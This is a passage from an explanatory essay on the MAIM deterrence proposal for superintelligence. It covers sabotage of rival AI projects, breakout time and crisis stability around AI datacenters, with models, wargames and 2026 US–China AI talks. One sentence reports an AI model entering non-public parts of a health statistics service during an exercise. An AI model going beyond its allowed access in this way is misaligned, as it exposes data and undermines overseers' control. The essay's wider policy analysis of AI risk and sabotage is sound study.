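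*Superintelligence Strategy* describes several steps a state could take against a rival's AI project. Spies would first find out what the rival was doing. Covert sabotage could then spoil a training run so that the finished model performed worse than its makers had hoped. If that failed, the state could openly launch cyberattacks on datacenters or their power supply, then physically strike datacenters, and in the worst case widen hostilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that physical strikes are likely unnecessary, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the strategy reserves them as a last resort.

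The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. MAIM relies on the threat of wrecking a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than on MAD's threat of retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They reject the charge that such threats are aggressive, because they think a bid for total dominance can itself be considered an act of war.

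Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the proposal's prediction, that states will behave this way, from its recommendation, which rests on the claim that this is the safest way to reach superintelligence. The prediction holds only if states see a rival's project as intolerable, notice it in time, can sabotage it and can make the threat believable. The recommendation also requires the result to be stable.

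### Fear of a decisive lead

Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it "near-totally disempowered," meaning that either the Communist Party would lose power or China would stop being a great power.

The best reason for doubt is that China has nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable all of them before China noticed, and that dozens of surviving warheads would be enough to deter an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports a similar argument from the political scientist James Fearon, that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence.

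Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, doubts that there will be a decisive moment. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that advanced AI will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, and that scientists and factories will need years to turn its discoveries into power. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one, and that a government can't base its security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about their own plans.

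This premise depends on what governments believe, and so far they don't seem to believe in a decisive moment. Mazarr reports that most Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Chinese concern has since grown. In September 2026 China's state security minister wrote that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, according to Gunitsky's *We're all going to die?* (2026). But fearing for infrastructure gives a government a reason to improve its defences, and is a much lesser fear than that of conquest. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October, still did not think China was determined to race to superintelligence. Its leaders would probably be racing if they expected the winner to rule the world.

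Progress in 2026 makes this premise more plausible than it was when Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote. AI agents now do a crucial part of AI engineering, and Rendall and colleagues describe this as arguably an early stage of self-reinforcing progress. They think states would be most likely to risk war if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

### Noticing in time

Barnett and Scher, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to frontier AI development, state the condition for deterrence to hold. States must be able to detect and respond to a dangerous project within its breakout time, the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond what its rivals will tolerate. In other words,

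time to notice + time to decide + time to act < breakout time

If spies need 60 days to notice a breakout attempt, leaders need 30 to decide and saboteurs need 30 to act, the response takes about four months. That leaves a margin of about two months against a rival with a breakout time of six months, but it is too slow to stop one that needs only six weeks.

Estimates of the breakout time range from days to years. David Abecassis, who tests the proposal against the usual conditions for deterrence in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, thinks a recursion could take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections run from months to years. Delaney points out that a very fast recursion would take China by surprise, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead.

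Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that watching a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. Satellites show how big a campus is, but not whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to design the next model. To find out, a state would need spies or hackers inside the company. That seems feasible for now. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most labs "remarkably lax", and a start-up reached OpenAI's internal code in July 2026.

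The spies would also need to know which development to look for. Hendrycks and Khoja propose full recursion as a red line, meaning the point at which AI takes over research completely rather than helping people do it. Delaney objects that the change from one to the other is gradual, so a country could advance in small steps and never give its rival a clear reason to act. The growing share of research that AI did in 2026 strengthens this objection, and nothing visible from outside would show when AI had taken over completely.

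Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. This is a fair point about threats in general, but it is weak evidence for MAIM, because a country gains little by shutting down the American power grid in peacetime but might give up a great deal by stopping short of superintelligence.

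AI that can do research also shortens breakout time. Barnett and Scher warn that a country with such models might break out quickly even with few chips, so an agreement might have to require the country to delete the models. Inspectors would find it hard to verify that the models had been deleted, because copies are easy to hide.

The number of projects to watch will probably grow too. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models how the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls once someone has demonstrated it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. A superpower might be able to watch a handful of American and Chinese labs, but watching dozens of smaller projects in other countries, many without a giant campus, would be much harder.

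### How much delay sabotage buys

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI development is easy to sabotage because it needs billions of dollars of hardware in large, hot datacenters that can't easily be put underground. They also think powerful states could block the supply of AI hardware for months or years.

The record of cyberattacks is less encouraging for a saboteur, since victims usually recover within days. Quietly spoiling a training run might delay a developer for longer, but the intern who interfered with training at ByteDance already had access, which an outside saboteur would need to gain. Barnett and Scher also ask whether states could repeat sabotage indefinitely, since the victim learns from each attempt what to fix.

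Physical destruction lasts longer, but growth makes up for much of it. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year and new chips keep arriving on schedule after an attack. The delay in years is then

delay = log₂(1 + f/k)

where

- f is the share of the country's chips that the attacker destroys
- k is the number of chips the project needs, as a multiple of the stock before the attack (at least 1)

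If the attacker destroys 90% of the chips and the project needs as many as the country had before the attack, the delay is about 11 months. If the project needs twice as many, the delay is just over six months, and if it needs four times as many, three and a half. A single attack therefore causes the longest delay if it comes late, but by then the project is closer to success and misjudging its progress has worse consequences.

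A government could reduce the delay further by giving the surviving chips to one developer. OpenAI had roughly 13 to 20% of American computing power at the end of 2025 and used about half of it for research and development. If the United States lost 90% of its chips and gave the remaining tenth to one lab for research alone, that lab would have about as much research capacity as OpenAI had before. This would be slow to organise because the chips would be scattered, and everyone else would lose their AI services, but a government that thought it was in a race for survival might do it.

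The calculation is based on two assumptions that favour the defender, that replacement chips keep arriving and that undamaged buildings are ready to house them. An attacker who also destroyed Taiwan's chip plants could stop most replacements for years, but would have to attack a third party and would lose much of its own chip supply.

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a 2025 RAND critique by Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, concludes that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Stopping a single project might require hitting fewer targets. But the three largest campuses hold only about a fifth of the power capacity in Epoch AI's database, so a developer that lost one of them would have other sites to use.

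Distributed training, in which several sites work on one model, makes a project harder to stop with a few strikes. Delaney counts distributed training and hardened underground datacenters among the main reasons sabotage might fail, but notes that moving to them would slow the United States and might let China catch up. China could also claim to have planted hidden faults in American models. If the Pentagon couldn't rule this out, it might not trust the models with weapons, even if the claim was false.

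Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will delay superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on something more dependable. They don't claim that sabotage can prevent it for ever. A single attack would probably cause a shorter delay than they hope for, so the attacker would have to keep attacking or persuade the rival to stop.

### Whether the threat is believable

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised a problem that makes it difficult to persuade a state to give up an AI project by threatening sabotage. The state loses the project whether it gives up or suffers sabotage, so it might as well press on unless sabotage would bring other losses too.

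Let V be what a state would gain by finishing first, q the chance that sabotage stops it, and C the extra cost of being sabotaged, such as ruined equipment and the danger of war. If giving up is worth zero, the state should give up only when

q × C > (1 − q) × V

C has to be more than a ninth of V if sabotage has a 90% chance of success, and more than V if it has a 50% chance. If leaders believe that finishing first would let them dominate the world, V is enormous, and unreliable sabotage won't deter them unless it threatens a catastrophe.

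Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even if it didn't make a rival give up. A rival would have to spend money on protection, might choose less dangerous research methods, and would reveal its intentions if it ignored repeated warnings. These are real advantages, but they would only slow a race and make it easier to observe, which is less than the name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" implies.

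Giving up has a payoff of zero only if the other side also stops. If China sabotaged American projects and kept building its own, the United States would have strong reason to retaliate. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for American restraint. That bargain would make American restraint much more likely, though both sides would still have to trust the monitoring.

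A threat to bomb datacenters inside a nuclear-armed country is especially hard to believe. Rendall and colleagues find it difficult to imagine either the United States or China starting a war over an activity that looks harmless, though they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. American officials also decided against a preventive attack on China when it had no bomb with which to retaliate. They studied ways to destroy its nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

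The attacks of 2026 weaken one of Delaney's doubts, that strikes on civilian AI projects lie far outside international norms. But Iran and Ukraine were each already at war, so neither had to decide whether to attack a rival in peacetime, as MAIM requires.

Threats of covert sabotage are much more credible. The United States sabotaged North Korea's nuclear programme without starting a war, even though North Korea already had nuclear weapons, but the sabotage did not stop the programme. The central difficulty with the proposed steps is that states are least willing to take the ones that might cause enough delay, and the others probably won't.

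Delaney is more optimistic, and gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months if it feared disempowerment. Delaney also gives a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Combined with the 70% chance that China feels threatened, these estimates give about a 25% chance that MAIM is correct as a prediction. The first 60% looks too high for cyberattacks alone, because in the calculation above, even destroying nine-tenths of a country's chips delays a project that needs twice the present stock by only a little more than six months.

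### Stability, and the case for staying vulnerable

Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM would be dangerous even if the threats were believable. Leaders on each side would watch the other's labs for signs of a breakthrough that nobody can define, and could start a war by mistake. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call this a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Mazarr also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear peace. In the Cold War neither superpower could gain by attacking first, because enough of the other's weapons would survive to retaliate. MAIM instead relies on each side being able to attack the other's AI successfully at any time, which rewards acting early.

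Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They argue that states would spy on one another and consider sabotage anyway, so it would be better to agree on warnings, limits and inspections. They think comparisons with MAD's assumptions are unhelpful, since MAD has survived although they were never fully met.

The fear would exist without the doctrine, but preparing for MAIM would add another danger. Hidden access to a datacenter looks the same whether the intruder means to spoil a training run or shut down the site on the first day of a war. An American company that found Chinese hackers in its cooling controls couldn't tell which they intended. After Volt Typhoon, most American officials would assume the hackers were preparing for war.

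China, which is behind in AI and needs the threat more, is also less able to carry it out. American bombers and missiles could reach much of China, but China would have a harder time reaching targets in Indiana and would have to destroy far more chips to achieve the same effect.

MAIM also conflicts with the effort to protect AI companies. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney goes further and lists policies that would suit someone who preferred MAIM to an American race, including not pursuing SL5 and building datacenters in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people. Barnett and Scher think security would need to be good enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for states to watch and sabotage each other. That is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale.

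At that level, a rival state could probably steal the weights as well. Delaney notes that this might calm the rival, since a country that can copy its opponent's models has less reason to fear a monopoly. However, the rival might lack the chips to make full use of them.

American experts mostly want to prevent sabotage of AI projects. Gekker and colleagues propose a national strategy that would threaten sanctions and diplomatic consequences for stealing weights or attacking AI infrastructure. Detailed plans would stay classified, and the public version would be deliberately vaguer. If the strategy worked, it would deter the sabotage on which MAIM depends. Better security could also be dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. A lab that reached SL5 in an ordinary building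 would be close to that position.

Some researchers at RAND would rather make attacks pointless. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop defences against new AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr would add formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI. Resilience fits the evidence on restoration time better than MAIM does, since spare capacity and dispersal have already limited the harm from real attacks. But resilience would also protect reckless projects, leaving a rival government fewer ways to intervene if a company were losing control of a dangerous system.

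Barnett and Scher think MAIM carries a high risk of war and a moderate risk of losing control of AI, and they prefer an agreed halt with monitoring. Although they disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about threats, both pairs ultimately want inspections. They cite as a model the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The United States left that treaty in 2020, Russia left in 2021, and China never joined.

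## Whether exposed AI infrastructure makes a crisis more dangerous

The last premise of the argument is that an attacker would judge disabling AI infrastructure to be worth the retaliation. Outside a crisis, few attacks on a nuclear power's territory would seem worth it. In a crisis, however, leaders compare attacking with waiting, and waiting looks worse if they expect the other side to strike first.

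### Crisis stability

Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by attacking first. Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, first set out the theory at length in a 1960 book. According to *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013), Schelling saw that the fear of a surprise attack could cause one. If each side's weapons can destroy the other's, a leader who would prefer peace may still launch to avoid being hit first. The other leader knows this, and so has more reason to launch too.

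Deterrence discourages a state that might want to attack, by making it likely to lose more than it would gain. Crisis stability matters even when neither state wants a war. Two countries can deter each other well for years and still have poor crisis stability if striking first gives a large advantage.

Arms-race stability means that neither side has reason to build more or better weapons out of fear that its opponent would gain by going first in a crisis. Acton sees crisis stability and arms-race stability as one phenomenon on different timescales. A frightened state can launch within minutes, raise its alert level within hours, move existing weapons within months or build new ones over years.

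Acton reserves these terms for nuclear weapons. Charles Hermann, a political scientist, uses a broader definition, in which each side is confident that the other has strong reasons not to start any major military action. Those reasons can include fear of reprisal or the expectation that an attack would fail. The broader definition suits datacenters better, since the first attack on one would probably be a conventional missile strike or a cyberattack.

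### When striking first looks better than waiting

Suppose a leader has to choose between striking first and waiting. Striking first looks better if

p > (W − F) / (W − S)

where

- p is the believed chance that the other side strikes first
- W is the payoff of peace
- F is the payoff of striking first
- S is the payoff of being struck first, which is the worst outcome

The condition follows from comparing F with the average payoff of waiting, which is p × S + (1 − p) × W.

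With illustrative payoffs of 0 for peace, −40 for striking first and −100 for being struck first, a leader does better by striking first if the probability of being attacked exceeds 0.4. If both sides protect their infrastructure, a first strike achieves less and being struck hurts less, so the payoffs might become −50 and −60, which would raise the threshold to 0.83. Peace is the best outcome in both cases, so deterrence holds, but crisis stability is much better when infrastructure is protected.

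Each leader's fear of attack can also increase the other's. Suppose each leader knows only that the other's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.7. If the other leader expects an attack with probability q, the chance that q exceeds their threshold, leading them to attack, is (q − 0.1) / 0.6. If both leaders start at 0.2, this chance is 0.17, then 0.11 in the next round of reasoning, and soon zero. If both start at 0.3, it rises to 0.33, 0.39 and 0.48, and a few rounds later each is certain that the other will attack. The tipping point is 0.25, well below the average threshold of 0.4. If the thresholds are spread equally widely around 0.83, the expected chance of attack falls to zero from any starting point.

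In these numbers, protecting AI infrastructure removes 40% of the harm from being struck first, which exaggerates its importance. If protection changed the payoffs only to −41 and −95, the threshold would rise from 0.40 to 0.43. Exposed infrastructure therefore makes a crisis much more dangerous only if a country's forces badly need it, and they don't badly need most commercial datacenters.

Acton notes that Cold War models of the incentive to strike first left out emotion, bad advice and miscalculation, which analysts could not easily quantify. The formula also leaves out these factors.

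### How exposure could lead to an attack

When AI systems are easy to disable, both sides have more reason to strike early. A side that disabled its enemy's targeting software on the first morning might gain a day or two. A side that expects to lose its own software has a reason to attack while it can still use the software to find targets. A commander who trusts the backups has less reason to hurry.

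A strike on an opponent's homeland might cross a threshold that the attacker can't see. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it might consider using nuclear weapons after "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on civilian infrastructure. The 2022 review referred instead to a narrow range of high-consequence attacks. Neither explained whether an attack on a datacenter would count, and an American president may not know either until one happens. A Chinese planner might think of a campus in Ohio as an expensive building with few people in it, while the president might see an attack on it as the first foreign missile strike on the mainland.

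Hidden access to networks can look like the start of an attack. Suppose that in a crisis American officials put the chance of a Chinese attack at 20%, then find an intrusion like Volt Typhoon's in a datacenter. If such an intrusion is twice as likely when China is planning an attack as when it is only spying, they should raise their estimate to 33%. A second, independent and equally strong warning would take it to 50%, which is above the 40% threshold for exposed infrastructure but below the 83% threshold for protected infrastructure. The intruder is also under pressure to use its access before the defender shuts it off.

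Some warnings will be fake. The Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence research body, reports that AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert circulated during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025.

A state whose window is closing may also attack because it expects its position to get worse, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked soon. In the formula, the expected decline lowers W, the value of peace. If W falls from 0 to −20, the threshold for exposed infrastructure drops from 0.4 to 0.25, and if W falls to −40, the leader strikes however unlikely an enemy attack seems. Japan attacked the United States in December 1941 partly because an American oil embargo was steadily weakening its forces.

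China could come to see American AI or American chip controls in this way, and MAIM exists to prevent a rival's breakthrough. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on chips that Chinese firms use in datacenters abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But most Chinese experts see AI as a long competition, so their government has no obvious deadline for acting.

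### Computing shared with nuclear command

Acton's later article *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) is about systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. American early-warning satellites, for example, are meant to detect nuclear missiles but also help shoot down conventional ones. China might attack them in a conventional war to get its missiles through. The United States could mistake this for preparation for a nuclear strike, or fear that it was losing its ability to limit the damage from one. Either could push it towards using nuclear weapons.

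A datacenter could be entangled in the same way. Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, is one of the American commands that use the Maven targeting software. No public evidence shows that nuclear warnings or launch orders depend on Maven. But an attacker trying to slow American targeting in the Pacific might also disrupt Strategic Command's work without knowing it, and American officials might not believe it was an accident.

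The danger is probably greater if the United States attacks Chinese systems than if China attacks American ones. China's Rocket Force operates both conventional and nuclear missiles, and one of them, the DF-26, can carry either kind of warhead. An American attack on computers that support DF-26 units could look to Beijing like an attempt to disarm it. China also has far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States, so it has more reason to worry about losing some of them.

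The war in Ukraine provides some evidence that attacks on entangled systems need not lead to nuclear war. Ukraine damaged a Russian early-warning radar in May 2024 and destroyed nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia could be fairly sure that the radar attack was not preparation for a Ukrainian nuclear strike. Russia would have had less reason for that confidence if the United States had attacked the radar.

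Governments could reduce this risk by running nuclear command on separate computers and telling each other that they do. Telling each other is harder, because a state that explains which datacenters have no nuclear role also helps its enemy choose targets.

### What Chinese writers say about striking first

Some of the Chinese authors CNA surveyed think AI will favour whoever strikes first, because it speeds up every step from finding a target to attacking it. One calls the ability to strike first the "eternal winning mechanism" in warfare. Another recommends hiding autonomous weapons in advance for surprise attacks. Some also expect AI to make war more likely, since cheap robots lower its cost and give weaker countries a better chance.

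Others disagree, comparing the destructive power of AI weapons to that of nuclear weapons and expecting that power to push states toward restraint in using them. One author wants a major power to be the first to promise not to develop highly automated weapons or use them offensively.

CNA found no discussion of the risk that a first strike might escalate the war, consistent with its earlier research on Chinese writing. It also noted that the enthusiasm for daring and unpredictable attacks conflicts with other PLA texts, which stress strategic and political stability.

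The articles, none newer than 2020, concern China's own AI weapons, not attacks on an enemy's datacenters. They matter in a crisis mainly because American officials may have read them. An official who believes that the PLA values striking first will estimate a higher p, and some Chinese officials presumably draw similar conclusions from American writing about speed.

### Wargames

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer tested how people react to this kind of exposure. The 580 players worked in teams that led a fictional nuclear-armed state through a crisis. Some teams had a secret cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command, some learned that their own was vulnerable, and others faced both conditions or neither.

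Contrary to a simple reading of Schelling, the vulnerable teams did not rush to use nuclear weapons, but they were more willing to delegate or automate launch authority, which raises the risk of an accident. The researchers worried more about the teams with the cyber weapon, because those teams trusted it too much and planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. If the same is true of AI infrastructure, the side with hidden access to the other's datacenters may be more dangerous than the side that fears losing its own.

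Taiwan wargames give mixed evidence on homeland strikes. In *Dangerous Straits* (2022), a game set in 2027 and run by the American think tank CNAS, the American side struck mainland China, and the Chinese side later detonated a nuclear weapon off Hawaii as a warning. CSIS played a Chinese invasion 24 times for *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023) and advised American planners not to count on striking the mainland, because a president might refuse permission for fear of nuclear escalation.

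None of these games was about AI datacenters, and players who know they are in a game may take risks that real leaders would avoid. The cyber game is the best evidence of the three because the researchers changed one factor at a time and had many teams play.

### The case that exposure restrains both sides

In the Cold War, vulnerable missiles made crises more dangerous because a state that expected to lose its missiles had a reason to fire them first. Vulnerable cities arguably helped to keep the peace. They gave a state no reason to strike first, because it could still retaliate after losing a city and its enemy's cities were exposed too.

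A commercial AI campus is more like a city, because losing it would hurt the economy but leave the owner's forces able to retaliate, possibly against the attacker's datacenters. If that prospect lowers the payoff of striking first from −40 to −70, the threshold for striking first rises from 0.4 to 0.7. A cloud region that runs a command's targeting software is more like a missile silo, because losing it would weaken the owner's ability to retaliate. The same country can own both, so exposure may discourage an attack on one site and encourage an attack on another.

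The restraint would be uneven, since the United States has far more AI infrastructure to lose than China. But American leaders could retaliate against other targets, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Fear of nuclear retaliation is the main reason to expect that neither would bomb the other's campuses at the start of a war.

This fear does not prevent every attack. In May 2025, India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, bombed each other's air bases and agreed to a ceasefire after four days. They could judge each other's limits from a long history of limited fighting, which the United States and China lack. Nuclear threats also do little to deter covert cyberattacks, because few people would believe a government would launch a nuclear weapon over a datacenter going offline for a day.

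Critics of Schelling's theory have long argued that states go to war for political reasons, not merely because their weapons are vulnerable. Acton agrees, but replies that the theory only describes what happens once relations are already near breaking point. Exposed datacenters would not cause a crisis over Taiwan, but they could make one harder to control.

### Whether hardening calms or provokes

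Nuclear history mostly supports protecting vulnerable assets. States put missiles in silos and submarines to survive an attack, and a leader whose weapons will survive can wait before using them. But Acton points out that efforts to repair a weakness can look aggressive. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis the previous summer. He sent missiles to Cuba partly because he feared the Americans would exploit their advantage, and this led to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

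Defences are also more provocative when they weaken the other side's ability to retaliate. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences for this reason. A national missile shield would protect datacenters in Indiana, but it would also threaten China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

| Measure | How a rival might read it |
|---|---|
| Spare parts, backups and staff trained to work without AI | As ordinary prudence |
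| Spreading work over many sites | As prudence in peacetime, but as preparation for war in a crisis |
| Cutting a lab off from outside networks | As hiding a dangerous project, since its spies can no longer see inside |
| Moving a campus underground | As a sign that the owner expects an attack, or plans something that would provoke one |
| National missile defence | As an attempt to escape retaliation |

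The measures at the top of the table are also the cheapest, so a government can get much of the benefit before it has to worry about provoking anyone. The slower measures also carry the risk that a rival who relies on being able to sabotage a lab may prefer to act before the lab finishes its defences.

The timing of protective measures also matters. In August 1978, after two Soviet submarines came unusually close to the East Coast, the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases and then moved aircraft away from them. This made the bombers safer, but Acton warns that such moves can send signals that leaders don't intend. Shifting military work out of a threatened cloud region during a crisis would have the same drawback, so it is better to spread the work across regions in advance.

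### Measures between the United States and China

In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) argues that a country can cooperate with its enemies to prevent surprise attacks without giving up a strong military policy. The Cold War superpowers eventually did so, setting up a hotline in 1963 and agreeing in 1971 to warn each other of signs of interference with their missile warning systems.

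A promise not to attack certain sites would be a more ambitious step. India and Pakistan signed one covering their nuclear installations in 1988 and have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992. A similar list of AI campuses would reveal little, because the large ones are already visible in satellite images. But neither side could easily verify that the other's hackers had stayed out of its campuses, and a state that believed in preventive sabotage would not want to sign.

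The agreements the American and Chinese governments announced in 2026 are more modest. At their Beijing summit in May, President Trump and President Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Both also endorsed "strategic stability", but Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) compares the two governments' accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concludes that they meant different things by it. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the two countries' trade negotiators now coordinate the AI talks, which will probably focus more on export controls and the governance of models. Other officials would have to interpret a datacenter failure in a crisis.

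*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September the US and China discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Days later Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for such incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China writes "AI".

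The channel could help keep an incident from being mistaken for an attack. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If an American model did this to a Chinese government network during a crisis over Taiwan, a quick explanation might stop Chinese officials from treating it as the first move in a war. But they might not believe it, because a government that really was attacking would offer the same explanation.

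As of mid-November the governments had not announced who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what should happen after an alert. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave no start date either, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could still misread a technical event as an attack, EconoTimes reports. A working channel may also go unused in a crisis. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary just after an American fighter had shot down a Chinese balloon.

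Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen in November, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

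After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work, and the Irregular Warfare Center writes that the nuclear powers have not agreed on what human control means in practice. The rule would help prevent software from starting a war by mistake, but it would do less about the fear Schelling described, because human leaders are the ones who feel it.
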